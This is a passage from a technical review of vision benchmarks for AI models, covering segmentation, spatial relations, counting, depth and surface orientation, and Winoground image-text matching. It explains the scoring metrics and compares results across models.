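Much of Vision Banana's large lead on SA-Co Gold comes from using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to decide first whether the requested object is present. Most questions in this benchmark are about something that isn't in the picture, and Gabeur and colleagues hadn't trained Vision Banana to draw an empty mask. The combined score depends heavily on detecting presence correctly. The detector DINO-X has nearly the same mask quality as Vision Banana (55.2 against 56.0) but scores only 21.3 overall because it is poor at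 this. With Gemini's decisions, it could reach about 46. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier systems would also benefit from adding such a model.

Vision Banana's typical errors on this benchmark are merging separate objects into one mask and splitting a group that should share one. For example, it merged a row of post boxes, and it coloured each person separately when the prompt asked for "the crowd". Its masks also tend to be slightly smaller and finer than the ground-truth masks, which annotators made with the help of SAM. This lowers its score at strict IoU thresholds, even where its outline is arguably better.

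### What the base generator already knew

Gabeur and colleagues argue from these results that learning to generate images gives a model a general understanding of vision, much as learning to predict text does for language. In their view, the tuning only taught Nano Banana Pro how to present an understanding it already had. As evidence, they cite the small share of vision data and human ratings that found Vision Banana about as good as its base model at generating and editing images.

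The argument has a gap because a small share of a huge training mixture can still be many examples, and Google hasn't published the number. Gabeur and colleagues also didn't score the base model on the same benchmarks, which would have been the most direct test.

ProbeGen partly fills this gap, and its results support those claims for this model. Without tuning, Nano Banana Pro has a cIoU of 67.1 on RefCOCOg, against Vision Banana's 73.8, and a gIoU of 70.2 on ReasonSeg, against 79.3. The samples and prompts differ, so the score differences are approximate. Vision Banana's ReasonSeg evaluation also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each indirect request as a plain description, so tuning may account for only part of the 9-point difference there.

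The open generators fit the broad conclusion less well. Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, tested three untuned image editors on Cityscapes. The best, Qwen-Image-Edit, reached a mean IoU of only 25.7, even though its prompt listed just the classes present in each picture, while Vision Banana had to handle all 19 classes every time. Some of the shortfall again comes from format, because the editors sometimes found the right region but painted it the wrong colour. Qwen-Image-Edit scored 49.5 when the classes were merged into seven broad groups.

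*Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026), which applies one untuned editor to 25 tasks, also attributes its remaining errors partly to the fixed decoding rule and partly to the editor.

Two groups have since tried to reproduce Vision Banana with open models, and both called the result Open Vision Banana. In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) trained all the transformer weights of FLUX.2 Klein on public data. Their larger model scored 65.6 on Cityscapes without training on it. They raised this to 73.9 by having the model paint 20 masks for each image, with the colours assigned differently each time, and taking a vote across the decoded masks at each pixel. Unlike picking the best attempt, voting doesn't require the true mask. But Vision Banana's 69.9 apparently comes from one mask per image, so 65.6 is the fairer comparison.

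In *Open Vision Banana*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen-Image-2.1, raising its Cityscapes score from 21.5 to 38.6 at best in the main comparison. They trained small add-on matrices and left the model's own weights frozen, which may explain part of the difference. Jadon and colleagues lost about 12 points of mean IoU with a similar shortcut. Lin and colleagues also found that segmentation got worse as training went on, while depth estimation improved, so the two tasks seem to compete for the add-on's limited capacity.

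Jadon and colleagues then assessed the outlines separately from the colours by giving each connected region that the tuned model had painted the true class of most of its pixels. This raised the score for a single picture from 65.4 to 85.9. Early in training, the ordinary score was only 51.1, but the corrected score was already 83.6. The model learned to divide a street scene into sensible regions long before it could reliably paint them in the requested colours.

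This is only tentative evidence that the model mostly learns the format during tuning, because the correction relies on the ground-truth answers and overstates the performance of a model that breaks the picture into many small pieces. The early stage also came after about 2.4 million training examples, counting repeats and other tasks, so the model could have learned to find the regions during tuning.

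Results on ReasonSeg suggest the opposite. The smaller FLUX.2 Klein scored 18.5 before tuning and 41.2 after. Having a language model rewrite the requests added 26.7 points to the tuned version but only 5.6 to the untuned one. Even with a plain description of the target, the untuned version could rarely produce a good mask. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 without tuning or rewriting, so Gabeur and colleagues' finding may depend on that model's size or training data, neither of which Google has disclosed.

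Tuning can also teach a format too narrowly. In a smaller experiment, Jadon and colleagues gave each class a fixed colour in training. The model scored 53.9 with those colours but 7.1 when the prompt assigned new ones, because it had memorised the training colours and did not follow those in the prompt. Training with random colours raised the score with new colours to 51.0.

*Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation* (2026) avoids the format problem by extracting the mask from an editor's internal representations at an early stage of generation, instead of from the finished picture. A wrong colour or a redrawn scene therefore can't lower the score. The paper reports better results than earlier zero-shot methods on RefCOCO and its two variants. But the method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on Nano Banana or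 GPT-Image.

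## Scenes, relations and counting

"Scene understanding" loosely refers to several tasks that concern the picture as a whole. For the desk photograph, a tester could ask what kind of room it shows, what the cat is doing, whether the mug is left of the laptop, whether the desk supports the laptop, how many things are on the desk, which is nearest the camera, and which way the laptop's screen faces. A model can be good at one task and bad at another, so an average score across them is hard to interpret.

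Scene recognition works like object recognition. Places365 gives each photograph one of 365 scene labels, and accuracy measures how often a model gives that label. Answers outside the list and photographs with two reasonable labels therefore cause the same problems as on ImageNet. The other tasks need annotations of how things relate to each other.

### From annotated images to questions

Hudson and Manning built the questions in *GQA* (2019) from scene graphs, which list the objects in an image, their attributes, and labelled links between them. The links describe positions, such as "cat, on, desk", as well as actions and comparisons. A program turned the graphs into 22.7 million questions, each with the steps that lead to its answer. For "What colour is the mug to the left of the laptop?", the steps would be to find the laptop, find the mug to its left and read off the colour. Hudson and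 Manning also balanced the answers to lower the score a model can get by always giving the most common one.

The main metric is accuracy, which scores each question separately. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) lists five more metrics that came with GQA, including consistency, which measures how often a model's answers agree with each other. For example, a model that places the mug to the left of the laptop should also place the laptop to the right of the mug.

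*Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022), or VSR, uses true-or-false statements about images. Annotators saw two images and filled in a sentence template with one of a fixed set of relations, so that the sentence fitted one image and not the other. This discouraged them from choosing trivial relations such as "near to". The dataset covers 66 relations. *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models* (2024) gives two examples, "The person is ahead of the cow" (true) and "The cat is inside the toilet" (false). Guessing gets about half of the statements right. VSR also has a "zero-shot split", which uses the term in another sense, meaning that the training and test parts share no concepts.

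Photographs from the internet mostly show things in their usual places, so a model can often guess a relation from the names of the objects. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, controlled for this by photographing the same objects in different arrangements, such as a dog under a table and then on top of it. All 18 models they tested did poorly. A version of BLIP that came close to human accuracy on VQAv2 scored 56% on their three test sets. The researchers also found that LAION-2B, a widely used collection of images and captions, contains little reliable data on spatial relations.

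### Models that say yes too often

Current models do better on relations, but accuracy can hide a preference for one answer. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) selected 899 GQA questions that depend on a spatial relation, favouring long questions that combine several relations. It used a language model to remove questions like "Is the dog sitting?", which GQA classes as relational although answering them requires no second object. The table shows zero-shot results on the 895 yes-or-no questions. The last column is the average of the two before it.

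| Model | Accuracy | When the answer is yes | When the answer is no | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3% | 80.4% | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3% | 87.3% | 71.1% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 87.6% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 79.7% | 59.3% | 69.5% |

Because 63% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answered "yes" would score 63%, only 9 points below GPT-5.4. The imbalance also affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a point ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B in accuracy but a point behind when "yes" and "no" questions are weighted equally.

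Sousa and colleagues also had a judge model compare each model's written reasoning with the scene graph. Four of the nine systems tested were at least 79% accurate, yet the judge marked the reasoning behind more than 39% of their correct answers as unfaithful. The length of the reasoning may partly explain this. Claude's reasoning was about a third as long as the reference reasoning, and GPT-5.4's was about a quarter as long.

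### Counting, and two ways to average the errors

Counting tests score only the total. Di and colleagues compared three kinds of system on 500 images from PixMo-Points. Multimodal language models replied with a number. CountGD++, a specialist counting model, located and counted the objects. Image generators had to paint a small red dot on every object, and a program counted the dots. The program kept only saturated red pixels that had changed from the original photograph, so that a stop sign, for example, wouldn't count, and discarded anything that wasn't small and round. It can still count touching dots as one. Because the score doesn't depend on where the dots are, a missed object and a dot on the wrong object cancel out.

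The researchers reported two averages. If e₁ to eₙ are the differences between the predicted and true counts in n images, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) are

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + ... + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + ... + eₙ²) / n)

RMSE gives large errors much more weight than MAE does, because it squares them. Suppose four photographs contain 5, 10, 20 and 100 objects. Model A answers 5, 10, 20 and 80, with errors of 0, 0, 0 and 20. Model B answers 9, 16, 28 and 90, with errors of 4, 6, 8 and 10. Model A has the lower MAE (5 against 7), but Model B has the lower RMSE (7.3 against 10). Model A is the better choice for exact counts of a few objects, and Model B for avoiding large mistakes.

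| System | Type | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Multimodal | 4.4 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multimodal | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Image generator | 7.3 | 15.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Image generator | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Image generator | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| CountGD++ | Specialist | 16.7 | 46.7 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash has the lowest MAE, but all three scored generators have a lower RMSE than any of the multimodal models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-Image-2 have the same MAE, but GPT-5.4's RMSE is almost three times as high, so it must have made some very large errors, probably in crowded pictures. A few pictures can determine the RMSE. Ten with an error of 168 each would be enough to produce Gemini's. The other generators, including Qwen-Edit-2511 and Flux.2-dev, have no score because they didn't follow the instruction to paint dots.

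CountGD++'s MAE is nearly four times Gemini's. Di and colleagues attribute this to the many unusual categories in PixMo-Points, which differ from those in the specialist's training data. Most specialised counting models take a few marked examples of the object as their prompt, and according to *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026), which tests a range of them, only the CountGD family also accepts text. A test that supplies only a category name therefore excludes most specialised models. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that multimodal models often match or beat specialised counters when the prompt tells them to locate the objects first.

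Other counting tests accept only the exact number. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to count the cubes in towers where some cubes are hidden, and to count connected groups of cells. It also asked them which faces end up opposite each other when a flat pattern is folded into a cube. Thirty people answered 60 of the items.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
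| Opposite faces of a folded cube | 59.3% | 53.3% | 80.8% |
| Cubes in a tower | 33.3% | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| Connected groups | 28.3% | 7.3% | 64.3% |

Neither model made any formatting errors, so the output mapping can't explain the low scores. But exact matching treats a tower that is off by one cube the same as one that is off by ten, so these percentages don't measure how large the errors were.

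The answer format can also make a counting task much easier or harder. If a test offers five numbers and always puts the true count in the middle, a model can score 100% by choosing the third option without using the picture. Asking for several counts at once makes the task harder. A model that independently gets each colour's count right 80% of the time would get all six colours of a tower right only 26% of the time.

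### Depth from pairs of patches

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, the EPFL researchers tested depth with another prompt chain, on 100 computer-generated indoor scenes from the Hypersim dataset. A program divides each picture into superpixels, marks two of them at random and asks the model which is farther from the camera. After many such questions, the program gives each patch i a depth value xᵢ. For every pair in which the model judged patch i to be farther than patch j, it adds the penalty

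(xᵢ − xⱼ − 1)²

and then looks for the values with the smallest total. (A further term keeps neighbouring patches similar.) Suppose the model judges the wall to be farther than the laptop, the laptop farther than the cat, and the wall farther than the cat. Ignoring the further term and setting the cat at 0, the best values are 0.67 for the laptop and 1.33 for the wall. If the model contradicts itself and puts the cat behind the wall, all three get the same value. The method can therefore absorb some wrong answers, as long as enough others disagree with them.

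The table shows how often the models judged a pair correctly, and the rank correlation between the final depth order and the true one. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| System | Pairs judged correctly | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Omnidata (specialist) through the chain | 93.7% | 0.81 |
| o4-mini | 74.1% | 0.58 |
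| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.1% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.1% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 | 67.5% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.8% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.9% | 0.44 |
| Blank image | 54.2% | 0.25 |

All the models score 12 to 20 points above the blank image, but even the best is about 20 points below the specialist. With perfect answers the chain reaches a correlation of 0.83, so it isn't what limits the models. The blank image does better than chance because GPT-4o, told to imagine a room, tends to place whatever is higher in the picture farther away. The models showed the same tendency with real pictures, often placing the ceiling too far back.

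Image generators can show depth as shades of grey. Di and colleagues rescaled and shifted the shades to fit the true depths as closely as possible, then measured the average error as a percentage of the true depth. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, GPT-Image-2 had an error of 11.2% and Nano Banana Pro 12.3%, against 4.5% for the specialist Depth Anything V2. Qwen-Edit-2511 had an error of 5.6% on NYUv2, and on the street scenes of KITTI its error was 8.9%, lower than the specialist's 10.3%. Qwen-Edit-2511's developers say its training included depth estimation, so Di and colleagues treat this result as close to supervised.

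### What a negative correlation means

Surface orientation was much harder for the models. The EPFL researchers again showed them pairs of patches and asked which one faces more to the right, which more upwards, and which more forwards. They then ranked the patches in each direction, as they had for depth.

| System | Left-right | Forwards | Up-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnidata through the chain | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
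| Llama 3.2 | 0.41 | 0.22 | −0.42 |
| o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.17 | 0.04 | −0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.19 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.39 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Blank image | −0.48 | 0.11 | −0.61 |

Random answers would give a correlation near zero, so a clearly negative correlation means that the model follows a rule that gives the wrong direction. On the blank image, where GPT-4o had only two rectangles to compare, it judged the right-hand one to face more to the right. This suggests that it confuses where a surface is with where it faces. A model that does this will get negative correlations indoors, because the wall on the right of a room usually faces left, and the floor, at the bottom of the picture, faces up.

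A model could also reverse the left-right order by perceiving a surface correctly but describing it from the wrong point of view, for instance by giving the surface's own left instead of the viewer's. The correlation alone can't separate the two errors, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's −0.39 is close to the −0.48 for a blank image, so reversing its answers wouldn't be good evidence that it had seen the surfaces. Pictures of a box from outside would help tell the errors apart, because a side on the right of the box can face right.

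GPT-4o's correlation for the up-down direction ranged from −0.63 to 0.65 across five prompts, depending on their wording, and asking it to reason first greatly improved the result. Its left-right errors mostly remained. Reasoning models did better on the left-right direction. On the ten pictures hardest for GPT-4o, o3 had a left-right correlation of 0.48 and o1 of 0.24, against −0.30 for GPT-4o. Choosing the pictures by GPT-4o's failures exaggerates this gap, so o4-mini's lead over GPT-4o on all 100 pictures (0.22 against −0.14) is better evidence. More reasoning effort did not consistently help.

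No image generator that Di and colleagues tried could reliably map surface orientation without training. Some produced maps with plausible colours but wrong directions.

### When the picture misleads

Newer models still infer depth from positions in the picture. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested this with computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a flat floor. Its statements cover five relations: closer, taller, touching, between, and whether one object would fit through the gap between two others. Each relation has a shortcut that uses only the flat picture, such as comparing widths in pixels. Dan balanced the statements so that the shortcut is right exactly half the time.

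In one scene, a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects, since the gap measures 1.85 units on the floor and the cube 1.12. In the image, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, because the cube is nearer the camera. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, answered that the cube wouldn't fit.

Dan compares a model's accuracy where the shortcut is right with its accuracy where the shortcut is wrong. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 96% where the shortcut was right and 61% where it was wrong, a gap of 35 points. The gap was 25 points for Gemini and 21 for Claude. Part of each gap has other causes, because the misleading "touching" items all involve a hidden contact and many of the "between" items are borderline. Without these two relations, the gaps are 27 points for GPT-5.5, 21 for Gemini and 12 for Claude. On the misleading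 "fits" items, GPT-5.5 scored 33%, worse than guessing, though high reasoning effort raised this to 57%.

Ordinary photographs would rarely reveal this reliance on shortcuts. When Dan placed objects at random, the shortcuts for four of the relations gave the correct answer 82% to 99% of the time, so a model that uses them can do very well on a benchmark of natural scenes. But the three models' accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower on CV-Bench photographs that break the usual pattern, with the lower object farther away.

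### Replacing the picture with a description

A model can answer a question about a scene wrongly because it misperceives the scene or because it reasons badly about it. One way to separate these causes is to give the language model a written description in place of the image. Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan (2024), in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models*, did this with generated scenes, for which a complete description exists. They compared BLIP-2 with Flan-T5, the language model inside it, and GPT-4V with GPT-4.

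Flan-T5, given a text description of each image, beat BLIP-2, given the image itself, by 6 to 7 points on CLEVR, which shows simple shapes, and by 17 to 18 points on PTR, which shows furniture made of parts. GPT-4 beat GPT-4V by about 17 points on CLEVR. On GQA, which uses photographs, the larger Flan-T5 scored 78.7% and its BLIP-2 counterpart 56.8%. On CLEVR's counting questions, however, BLIP-2 did better from the image than Flan-T5 did from the description.

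These differences probably overstate how much of the problem is visual perception, because the descriptions also supplied some of the reasoning. For every object in CLEVR, they listed which other objects were to its left, to its right, in front of it and behind it, so answering a question about a relation only required looking it up. On PTR, questions about relations were among those with the largest differences.

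Dan's stricter version of this control gives the objects' sizes and floor coordinates, so the model has to work out the relations itself. A program checks that these numbers are enough to answer every question. The table shows accuracy on the medium scenes, with the shortcut gap in brackets.

| What the model receives | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 86% (21) | 78% (35) | 82% (25) |
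| Image and a map from above | 93% (4) | 93% (5) | 92% (5) |
| Coordinates only | 96% (6) | 92% (6) | 93% (4) |
| Coordinates and exact definitions | 99% (0) | 100% (0) | 99.5% (0) |

When given coordinates and definitions, the models make almost no mistakes, so they can do the reasoning. Part of the error came from interpreting "between" more loosely than the benchmark's definition. Most of the remaining difficulty is in working out the layout from the picture. Dan also asked the models to draw each scene from above. They mostly kept the objects in the right depth order but made the distances in depth too short. On medium scenes, the ratio of depth to width was 83% of its true value in Claude's maps and 61% in GPT-5.5's, the same as if GPT-5.5 had copied positions straight from the picture.

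How an image is drawn can affect performance even when no depth is involved. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tests models on the same grids drawn in two ways, with cells as either text characters or filled squares. With characters, Claude and ChatGPT got about 91% of the cells right and had an F1 of 84%. F1 is the better measure here because answering "all empty" would get 89% of the cells right in the sparsest grids. With squares, the models' F1 dropped by 34 to 54 points. Both versions contain the same information, so the models seem to locate things much better when they can read them as text.

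### Writing out the steps

Reasoning models did well on surface orientation, but asking a model to think step by step often makes its spatial answers worse. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found this across 17 models and 13 datasets, and attributed it to models inventing visual details as they reason.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) traced the errors in 15 open models and found that once a model has written that one shape is in front of another, its answer mostly follows that sentence. Zhang kept a model's written reasoning, without its conclusion, and swapped the image for one with the opposite depth order. Across seven models, this moved the answers by only 2 to 9 points, on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image. When the models answered directly, the same swap moved their answers by up to 77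 points. Among 3,014 questions that models answered correctly when responding directly but incorrectly after reasoning, 57% of the written explanations ended in a false relation. In another 24%, the model stated the relation correctly but then chose the wrong option.

The six closed models in the study scored no lower when they wrote out their steps. In the image-swap test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered from the new image even when it contradicted what they had written. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 answered from their text, but Zhang had run these three with reasoning switched off, so the difference may be due more to that setting than to the models. Adding "think step by step" to every prompt may therefore lower the scores of open models but not closed ones.

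## Image-text matching

An image-text matching test measures how well a model identifies which texts belong to which images. The oldest version is retrieval, in which the model ranks the captions for each image or the images for each caption. One retrieval dataset is Flickr30k, whose usual test set has 1,000 photographs. Recall at 1 is the share of searches in which a correct match ranks first, and recall at 5 is the share in which one ranks in the top five.

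### Getting a score from a language model

Ranking requires a score for every pair of image and text. A dual-encoder model encodes each image and each text once and uses the similarity of the two vectors as the score, so matching 1,000 images with 1,000 captions takes 2,000 runs. A multimodal language model has to process each pair together, which takes a million runs, and the tester has to derive a score from its output.

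One way to score how well an image matches a text is to use the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked about the match. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used this probability with class descriptions. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) ask whether the image shows what a given text describes and call the resulting probability VQAScore.

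Another option is the likelihood of the caption. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, have the model read the caption word by word and multiply the probabilities it gives to each word:

P(text | image) = P(w₁ | image) × P(w₂ | w₁, image) × ... × P(wₘ | w₁ ... wₘ₋₁, image)

Scoring captions by their probability given the image favours sentences that are common anyway. Suppose a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen, and the model gives "people are cooking in a kitchen" a probability of 0.004 and "people are posing in a kitchen" 0.003, so the wrong caption scores higher. If the probabilities without the photograph are 0.002 and 0.0005, the photograph has doubled the probability of the "cooking" caption but multiplied that of the "posing" caption by six. The researchers therefore divide each caption's probability given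 the image by P(text)^α, where α is between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). They estimate P(text) by showing the model images of random noise.

Both methods need the model's word probabilities. Without them, the tester can ask the model for a written rating or yes-or-no answer, or show it two captions and ask it to choose one.

### Why ordinary retrieval isn't enough

A model can do well at retrieval without using word order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in COCO and Flickr30k captions, and most models lost little accuracy. The same happened when they cut each image into nine patches and shuffled those. If only one photograph in 1,000 shows a horse and grass, a model can find it from the words "eating the grass horse the".

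### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test that models can't solve from the words alone. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Four experts wrote the captions and searched the Getty Images collection for matching pictures.

Let s(C, I) be the model's score for caption C with image I, and let C₀ belong to I₀ and C₁ to I₁. Each item scores 1 if it passes the following conditions and 0 otherwise:

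text score: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)

image score: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)

group score: all four conditions hold

The text score tests whether the model picks the right caption for each image, and the image score whether it picks the right image for each caption. (Some later papers swap the two names, so it is worth checking the formula.)

The text score depends on two comparisons between separate pairs of the four scores. If the four scores are random, each comparison comes out right half the time, so the chance level is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same holds for the image score. The group score requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones. Four numbers have 24 possible orders, and the correct pairings take the top two places in 2 × 2 = 4 of them, so the chance level is 4/24 = 1/6. This differs from 1/4 × 1/4 because the text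 and image scores use the same four numbers.

These chance levels depend on how the model is questioned. If it makes four separate choices between two options, guessing passes the group score only 1/16 of the time. If it answers only yes or no, the text, image and group scores are the same, because an item passes any of them only when all four answers are right. In tests by Lin, Pathak and colleagues, VisProg scored 3.5% on all three measures and ViperGPT scored 7.8%, which is the pattern that yes-or-no answers would produce. Comparing those results with 1/4 or 1/6 makes them look worse than they are.

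The table combines results from Thrush and colleagues; Lin, Pathak and colleagues; *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025); and *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025).

| System | Source of the score | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Share who said the caption matches | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Probability of "yes" | not reported | not reported | 69.8% |
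| CLIP-FlanT5 | Probability of "yes" | 60.0% | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4V | Score requested in the prompt | 44.5% | 49.0% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Probability of "yes" | 45.5% | 41.3% | 29.8% |
| SigLIP 2, giant version | Vector similarity | 38.8% | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| CLIP, large version | Vector similarity | 27.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Chance | Random numbers | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

The multimodal language models do much better than the dual-encoder models here, the reverse of the early ImageNet results. LLaVA-1.5 is built on a CLIP image encoder, so the encoder's output must contain more information about how a scene is arranged than CLIP's matching score reflects. A language model may not be necessary to do well on this task. *BEiTScore* (2026) reports that an encoder that processes image and text together beat two caption scorers based on language models, EXPERT and FLEUR, on Winoground.

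The scoring method also affects the result. Lin, Pathak and colleagues also tried three methods that split a caption into simpler questions for LLaVA-1.5 to answer. Its group score was between 10.0% and 15.5%, about half or less of its score when they used the probability of "yes". Some of the questions made no sense, such as "is the someone talking on the phone?" for a caption about someone talking angrily on the phone while another person sits happily. For one of the methods, LLaVA-1.5 also answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no".

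CLIP's image score of 11.5% is below chance, but this doesn't mean that its match scores are less informative than random numbers. If one of the two photographs gets the higher match score with both captions, the model picks it both times and fails the item. Random numbers don't have this bias, which is strongest when the photographs are alike. On items whose two photographs come from the same series, a smaller version of CLIP had an image score of zero, while people got 91.3%.

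The human scores are probably too low. Crowdworkers saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. Each pair was rated by at least ten people, and its score was the share who said yes. All ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its images, so the two pairs tied and the item counted as a failure. Thrush and colleagues expect people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together.

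### Items that are hard for other reasons

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 items and found that many test something besides word order. In some, a caption fits both images when read on its own. In 38, an important detail is small, blurred or hidden in the background, and CLIP's image score on these items was zero. Others have unusual images or awkward captions, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. Some need outside knowledge, for example that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear is not.

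A few items are easier than intended because reordering the words changes what the words refer to. In "banana split", for instance, "split" is part of the name of a dessert. Of the tagged groups, only these items had CLIP scoring above chance on all three measures.

171 items have none of these complications. Dual-encoder models do only slightly better on these, so the complications are probably not the main reason for the low scores. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* reports that the group score of the giant SigLIP 2 rises only from 13.3% to 15.2%, and that of a smaller SigLIP 2 from 10.8% to 11.7%.

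The strict scoring hides other differences between models. CLIP and LXMERT, an older model, both have group scores below chance. But when Diwan and colleagues had models search all 800 images for the one that fits each caption, CLIP ranked the right image in its top ten for 81.3% of the captions, and LXMERT did so for 26.5%.

### Is the group score too strict?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score systematically understates what models can do. Suppose a model gives these scores to one item:

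| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Image 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The text score passes because each image scores higher with its own caption (0.9 against 0.7, and 0.6 against 0.3). The image score fails because caption 1 scores 0.7 with the wrong image and only 0.6 with the right one, so the group score fails too. But there are only two ways to pair each caption with a different image, and the correct pairing has the higher total, at 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 against 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.

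Their replacement, GroupMatch, gives the item a 1 if

s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀) + s(C₀, I₁)

With random scores, each of the two pairings is equally likely to score higher, so chance for GroupMatch is 1/2. The ratio between the two measures' chance levels grows with the size of the group. With three images and three captions, chance is 1/60 for the group score and 1/6 for GroupMatch.

The table shows their Winoground results. The last column comes from a further step, in which they train the model on the test items.

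| Model | Group score | GroupMatch | GroupMatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% | not tested |
| SigLIP, large | 13.0% | 69.5% | 72.8% |
| SigLIP, base | 10.3% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 7.3% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| CLIP, base | 7.3% | 60.0% | 65.4% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 50.0% | |

The argument is right that GroupMatch isn't affected when a model scores one image higher with every caption, because this adds the same amount to both sides of the inequality. In the example, subtracting 0.25 from both scores of image 0 makes all four of Winoground's comparisons correct. The model's scores did reflect the difference between the captions, but they weren't on the same scale for the two images.

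Whether that matters depends on the use. Someone searching a photo collection for caption 1 would get image 0, and the image score correctly counts this as an error. GroupMatch suits cases where the user already knows that each of two captions matches exactly one of two images, with no image shared.

The new percentages also overstate how many items the models can solve, because they include correct guesses. The base SigLIP's 67% on GroupMatch is what a model would get by solving 34% of the items and guessing the rest, so SigLIP is well above chance but far from reliable. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 would have solved 83% of the items, or 64% if the calculation uses its group score.

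Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-4.1 is the first model to surpass human performance on Winoground, but they compare its 91.4% on GroupMatch with a human group score of 85.5%. Every item that is correct under the group score is also correct under GroupMatch, so people would get at least 85.5% on GroupMatch and probably more. On the group score, GPT-4.1 is almost 16 points behind people. The model dates from April 2025, and newer models may well have closed that gap. Zhu and colleagues chose it because GPT-5 didn't provide word probabilities at the time.

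### Training on the test items

Zhu and colleagues can also turn a GroupMatch result into a group score. They train the model on the pairing it chose for each item until its scores match those pairings. Items it paired correctly then pass the group score too. The training adds no knowledge about the images, so the higher group score contains the same information as GroupMatch.

Their main method, test-time matching, also trains the model on its own pairings. The model pairs the images and texts in every item, and the program calculates the better pairing's lead over the other (0.5 in the example above). The program keeps the pairings with the largest leads, typically for 15% to 30% of the items, and trains the model on them as if they were correct. It then repeats this with a lower threshold for the lead, until the training covers more than 90% of the test set. The dual-encoder models went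 through ten rounds.

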